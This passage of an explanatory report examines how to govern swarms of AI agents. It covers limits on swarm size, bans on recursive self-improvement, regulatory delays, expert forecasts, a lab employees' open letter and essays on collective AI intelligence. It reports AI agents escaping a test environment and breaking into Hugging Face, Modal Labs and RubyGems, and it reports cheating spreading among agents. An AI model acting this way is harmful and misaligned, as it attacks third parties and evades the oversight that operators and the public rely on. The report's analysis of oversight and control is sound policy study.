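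The framework is an unenforced guide for organisations that want to behave well. It leaves out cases where a person breaks the agreed rules, and it makes no policy recommendations. For some risks in open environments, it can only describe the gap in oversight, because no existing body can act. The July attack, however, occurred under singular governance. OpenAI could have stopped every agent involved, but that power was of little use while its staff didn't know what the agents were doing.

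### Limits on the size of swarms

The management scholar Tom Davenport would ban large swarms. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), he argues that agents need a person who follows what they do, and that people can do this for perhaps fewer than ten agents. Taken literally, that limit would rule out the Navier–Stokes run, Anthropic's DNA search and even the 16 agents that built a C compiler.

A government would probably have to enforce a limit on the number of agents in a swarm, with access to companies' records of what their computers were running. The number of agents would be easier to check than most safety requirements, since no one would have to judge how capable or well-behaved the agents were. But the law would have to define when agents belong to the same swarm. A limit on deliberate teams would not have stopped OpenAI from starting its 1,200 agents in July, because it never meant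 them to work together. A limit on all the agents a company runs would shut down ordinary services with millions of users.

Operators could also get around a limit on the number of agents. They could divide 10,000 agents into 1,112 teams of nine or fewer and let the teams read one another's published results. Or they could use fewer but faster agents, or let a small team work for longer. A limit on a project's total computing power would be harder to avoid in these ways, but the law would have to define what counts as one project.

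The main objection to a blanket ban is that it would stop useful work that software can check reliably, such as a proof in Lean, along with work that nobody can check. It would also block some methods of oversight, since a company could not assign a separate monitor to each of nine agents without exceeding the limit. Davenport doubts that agents can be trusted to monitor one another and wants people to do the monitoring. An intermediate rule could let a swarm grow only as far as its operator could show that its checks kept up, but someone would then have to judge those checks.

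### A ban on recursive self-improvement

Another proposal would restrict what the agents work on. In November 2026, US Representative Greg Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had already introduced a much broader bill, which would also create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Such a department could enforce the narrower ban.

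The ban would apply to the feedback loop that the growth models describe, whether the AI model involved was public or unreleased. It would not cover a swarm that attacked computers or searched for new enzymes.

Ordinary programming is hard to distinguish from self-improvement. AI systems already write most of Anthropic's code, so a broad ban on self-improvement would outlaw the way leading companies now work. If the law banned only fully automated research, a company could keep a few people nominally in charge and retain most of the speed. Some work also has several uses. A swarm that finds a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers improves both weather forecasting and AI training, whatever its operator intended.

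Lawmakers could use a measure like Anthropic's to prohibit companies from letting automated research double the pace of AI progress. But a regulator would depend on the company's own figures for how fast its AI was improving and how much of the gain came from automation. A national ban would also leave developers in other countries free to continue, which is a strong argument against it unless other governments agree to similar limits.

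### Hours for a swarm, months for a rule

Agents can finish a major project before most institutions have taken their first step.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's agents search DNA databases | 21 hours |
| OpenAI's agents reach the Navier–Stokes proof | 88 hours |
| Anthropic publishes an analysis of a riskier internal model | Up to 30 days after it recognises the risk |
| US agencies develop a test for covered models | 60 days allowed |
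| California sues OpenAI over the July attack | About four months after the attack |
| The EU amends its AI Act | 250 days after the proposal |

The EU figure runs from November 19, 2025, when the Commission published its proposal, to July 27, 2026, when the amendment took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). In that time, OpenAI could have completed 68 consecutive 88-hour runs.

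Governments can act much faster when they already have the necessary powers. On June 12, ten days after the executive order, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Conner describes the result as a licensing system in practice. But governments can use such powers only on what they know about. Releases are public, but officials may not hear of an internal run until the company announces the result. Davenport complains that OpenAI was very slow to report several break-ins by its agents, including one in May at RubyGems, a site where programmers share code.

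Rules already in place can apply from the first minute of a run, and software can enforce some of them as fast as agents act. Slow rulemaking therefore does the most damage when agents do something no existing rule covers.

Lawsuits can cover some of these cases, because a court can consider the harm and the precautions without asking how many agents took part. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Anderson notes that researchers had warned before the attack that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no member had. Those warnings may help California argue that the attack was foreseeable. A victory for the state could make other companies more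 careful with groups of agents, but a lawsuit comes after the harm and can take years.

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Governments could learn about a swarm while it was still working if they applied the disclosure principle to large internal runs and required companies to report each run when it started. A report filed 30 days after the start of an 88-hour run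 would arrive nearly four weeks after the run had ended.

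## What surveys, forecasters and named experts expect

How urgently governments need rules for groups of AI agents depends partly on how fast AI improves. Researchers have surveyed AI experts about this since at least 2012, but the main surveys covered AI progress as a whole and included no questions about how much capability many systems could add by working together. They therefore offer only indirect evidence about pooling.

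### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. Experts expected superintelligence to follow in less than 30 years.

The largest survey came a decade later, in autumn 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. About 15% of the people they contacted took part. Respondents had to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and judge what would follow. According to AI Impacts, which ran the survey, each participant received only one of three questions on an intelligence explosion, so each question has about 300 answers.

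| Median answer, supposing human-level AI exists | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that technological progress is dramatically faster 2 years later | 20% | 20% |
| The same, 30 years later | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than humans 2 years later | 10% | 10% |
| The same, 30 years later | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% |

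The argument in the last row is that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Respondents disagree widely about this argument, which the median doesn't show. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, 12% of respondents thought the argument quite likely to be correct and 26% thought it quite unlikely.

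The typical respondent therefore took the possibility of an explosion seriously but did not expect one soon after human-level AI. But the shortest period in the questions was two years, so the survey cannot show how many researchers expect a takeoff lasting months.

Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. If they are right, a company that adds AI researchers without adding chips may gain less than you would expect from the size of its new workforce. But many people answered 0% or 100%, so Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question.

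The respondents were pessimistic about oversight. Only 20% of the 912 who answered thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn an AI system's true reasons for a choice.

### Wording, selection and age

Small changes in a question can move the answers by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and asked others how likely it was to be feasible by certain fixed years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2047, and at every occupation by 2116.

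People who answer a survey about the future of AI may also differ from those who ignore it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the 2023 survey may have favoured an alarmist view. Grace and colleagues respond that a 15% response rate is within the normal range for a large survey of experts, which is true but doesn't rule out a skewed sample.

Some of the forecasts have proved too slow. In 2023, the respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI's agents solved one less than three years later. The respondents also expected AI to take 22 years to produce proofs worthy of the top mathematics journals. They could still be right about what follows human-level AI, but their record in mathematics gives little reason to trust their forecasts of how fast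 AI will improve.

Company leaders have often expected faster progress. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts such predictions with a study in which the average expert expected slower progress.

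### Experts and superforecasters

Skilled forecasters might avoid some of these errors. In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on other questions. The respondents estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast for two years before 2029.

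METR measured progress in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. To meet its test, effective compute had to grow as much in two years as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it would have to grow 729-fold a year to meet this test, far more than the 81-fold growth at which Anthropic would treat AI research as automated.

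The experts gave this a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Both groups then gave a second forecast, assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. A good result on day-long tasks would not have changed their forecasts much, because many already expected AI to do well on those by 2027.

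The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or world energy use doubling in a year. The experts' median probability was over 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent such events. Their low estimates therefore depend partly on people noticing problems and responding in time, which is harder when thousands of agents finish a project in days.

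There were only 18 participants, so the medians could easily have been different, and on several questions the answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Effective compute also leaves out most of what pooling might add. If 10,000 copies of an old model solved a problem that no single copy could, effective compute would not change unless their work led to a better model.

### Views inside and outside the companies

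*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

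Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail. Sceptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors, and several participants noted that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join these companies. Academics have incentives too, and one PhD student said that a researcher who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

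Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal connections. Their sample therefore includes many people who had already thought about the subject, and the figure of 20 out of 25 cannot be generalized to all AI researchers.

The participants' reasons are more useful than the totals. Two participants thought the hard part of research would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce large numbers of ideas. This agrees with the mathematics of repeated attempts, where a weak verifier limits the gain from extra attempts. Another participant expected automated research to look like "increasing the labor supply", which is similar to pooling. The interviewers did not ask how much each added worker would contribute.

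Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. The Navier–Stokes run a year later used an unreleased model, which fits the first group's expectation. The participants disagreed about fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. One called such a limit "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Several who doubted fixed limits preferred compulsory reporting, because nobody yet knows where to set a limit.

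### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

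The signatories of the open letter from frontier lab employees warn of a real risk that AI capability "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, considers this distinction a main reason so many people could sign.

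The first day's list had 1,134 signatories, according to a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, and 267 signed anonymously. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, and Willison (2026) gave a count of 1,324 on August 2. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

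Mowshowitz quotes an early count that put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The other employees may have disagreed, stayed silent for fear of their employer, or not seen the letter on its first day. The list therefore shows that some people at the top of several companies are seriously concerned, but not how common that concern is among their staff.

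Signing was also easy, since the letter commits no company to anything. Some critics dismiss such appeals as driven by profit, and a company in the lead could benefit if governments slowed its rivals. Others object that the letter is too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that human security measures would be useless once AI systems were seriously improving themselves, and that better oversight alone would not solve the problem.

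The letter does not mention groups of agents, even though hundreds of cooperating agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Tools that paced only automated AI research would not cover swarms with other goals, and neither would a ban on recursive self-improvement. In the signatories' published comments, an anonymous Meta employee warned that "an army of agents" could attack hospitals and schools around the clock. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules for public models alone could push the most advanced abilities into private systems, beyond independent scrutiny.

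### A social intelligence explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) predict in their *Science* essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, that the next leap in intelligence will come from societies of people and AI agents. They consider the usual picture of one mind improving itself almost certainly wrong.

Evans and colleagues argue first from history. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and law let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they served. These examples show that groups can achieve what individuals cannot, but the changes took centuries or longer. An "explosion" of this kind need not be a fast takeoff, and Evans and colleagues do not estimate its speed.

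Their second argument comes from experiments on reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Evans and colleagues report that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce internal debates between different perspectives, and that strengthening these debates improved accuracy. Training that rewarded only correct answers made the debates more common. This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but it weakens the case for using many agents, because one model can apparently argue both sides. Bertalanič and Fortuna likewise found that agents gained about as much from reconsidering their own answers as from discussing them with other agents.

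The experiments also give little support for choosing between better models and richer societies of agents. Kim and colleagues got mixed results with teams, and better models mattered a great deal to Anthropic's compiler project. These results fit the views of Naam and Trammell, who both expect limits on what extra agents can add, better than those of Evans and colleagues.

The essay is more persuasive on oversight. Evans and colleagues argue that people cannot correct billions of agents one at a time, and propose institutions with defined roles, as a court has a judge and a jury. For example, a government's AI system might audit a company's hiring algorithm. Srinivasan and colleagues' results with a safety lead support the use of defined roles. But a separate role does not make an auditor independent if it runs on a model similar to the one it audits.

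The network scientist Holme, in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, answers that groups also produce collective stupidity. Collective intelligence may have given humanity the knowledge it fed into AI, he suggests, but collective stupidity may now cancel out any further gains, so that neither people nor agents would get much further. He presents this as a possibility nobody has ruled out, and suggests pausing to find out. He also distrusts promises of imminent breakthroughs from people with a stake in them. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas all belong to a research team at Google.

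Vaid's cheating experiments and the groups that chose the wrong candidate despite having all the facts show that AI groups can behave stupidly. A complete standstill looks less plausible after the Navier–Stokes proof. Holme also cites diminishing returns in science as evidence that collective intelligence doesn't scale, but science could slow because the remaining ideas are harder to find, even if researchers work together as well as ever. These two causes are hard to tell apart using past data. Holme doubts that analogies with human society will stay useful, since developers may design agents that no longer resemble people.

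In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), the philosopher Christian List discusses the theory that companies and states are best understood as agents with goals. If this also holds for a swarm of AI systems, overseers would need to examine the goals of the whole group as well as the behavior of each member. In Flint and colleagues' work, a group could choose a different word from the one a lone agent would choose, which is a very simple parallel.

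In a November 2026 essay in *Noema*, Bariach and co-author Harry Law argue that safety depends on the environment agents share. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a full catch, so the captains who turned back have less reason to do so next time. Human captains face fines and damaged reputations, but agents often face neither. Bariach and Law therefore want as much investment in the rules and incentives between agents as in the training of each model. Baronchelli similarly thinks that the single model is the wrong scale for judging the behavior of agents that constantly deal with one another. Davenport would go further and outlaw large swarms.

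Vaid's experiments on the spread of cheating support much of the *Noema* argument, but Claude Opus 5.5 resisted it, which shows that the choice of model can matter as much as the environment. Bariach and Law agree that training safe agents is still essential. Their example depends on competitors with different values, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to one company.
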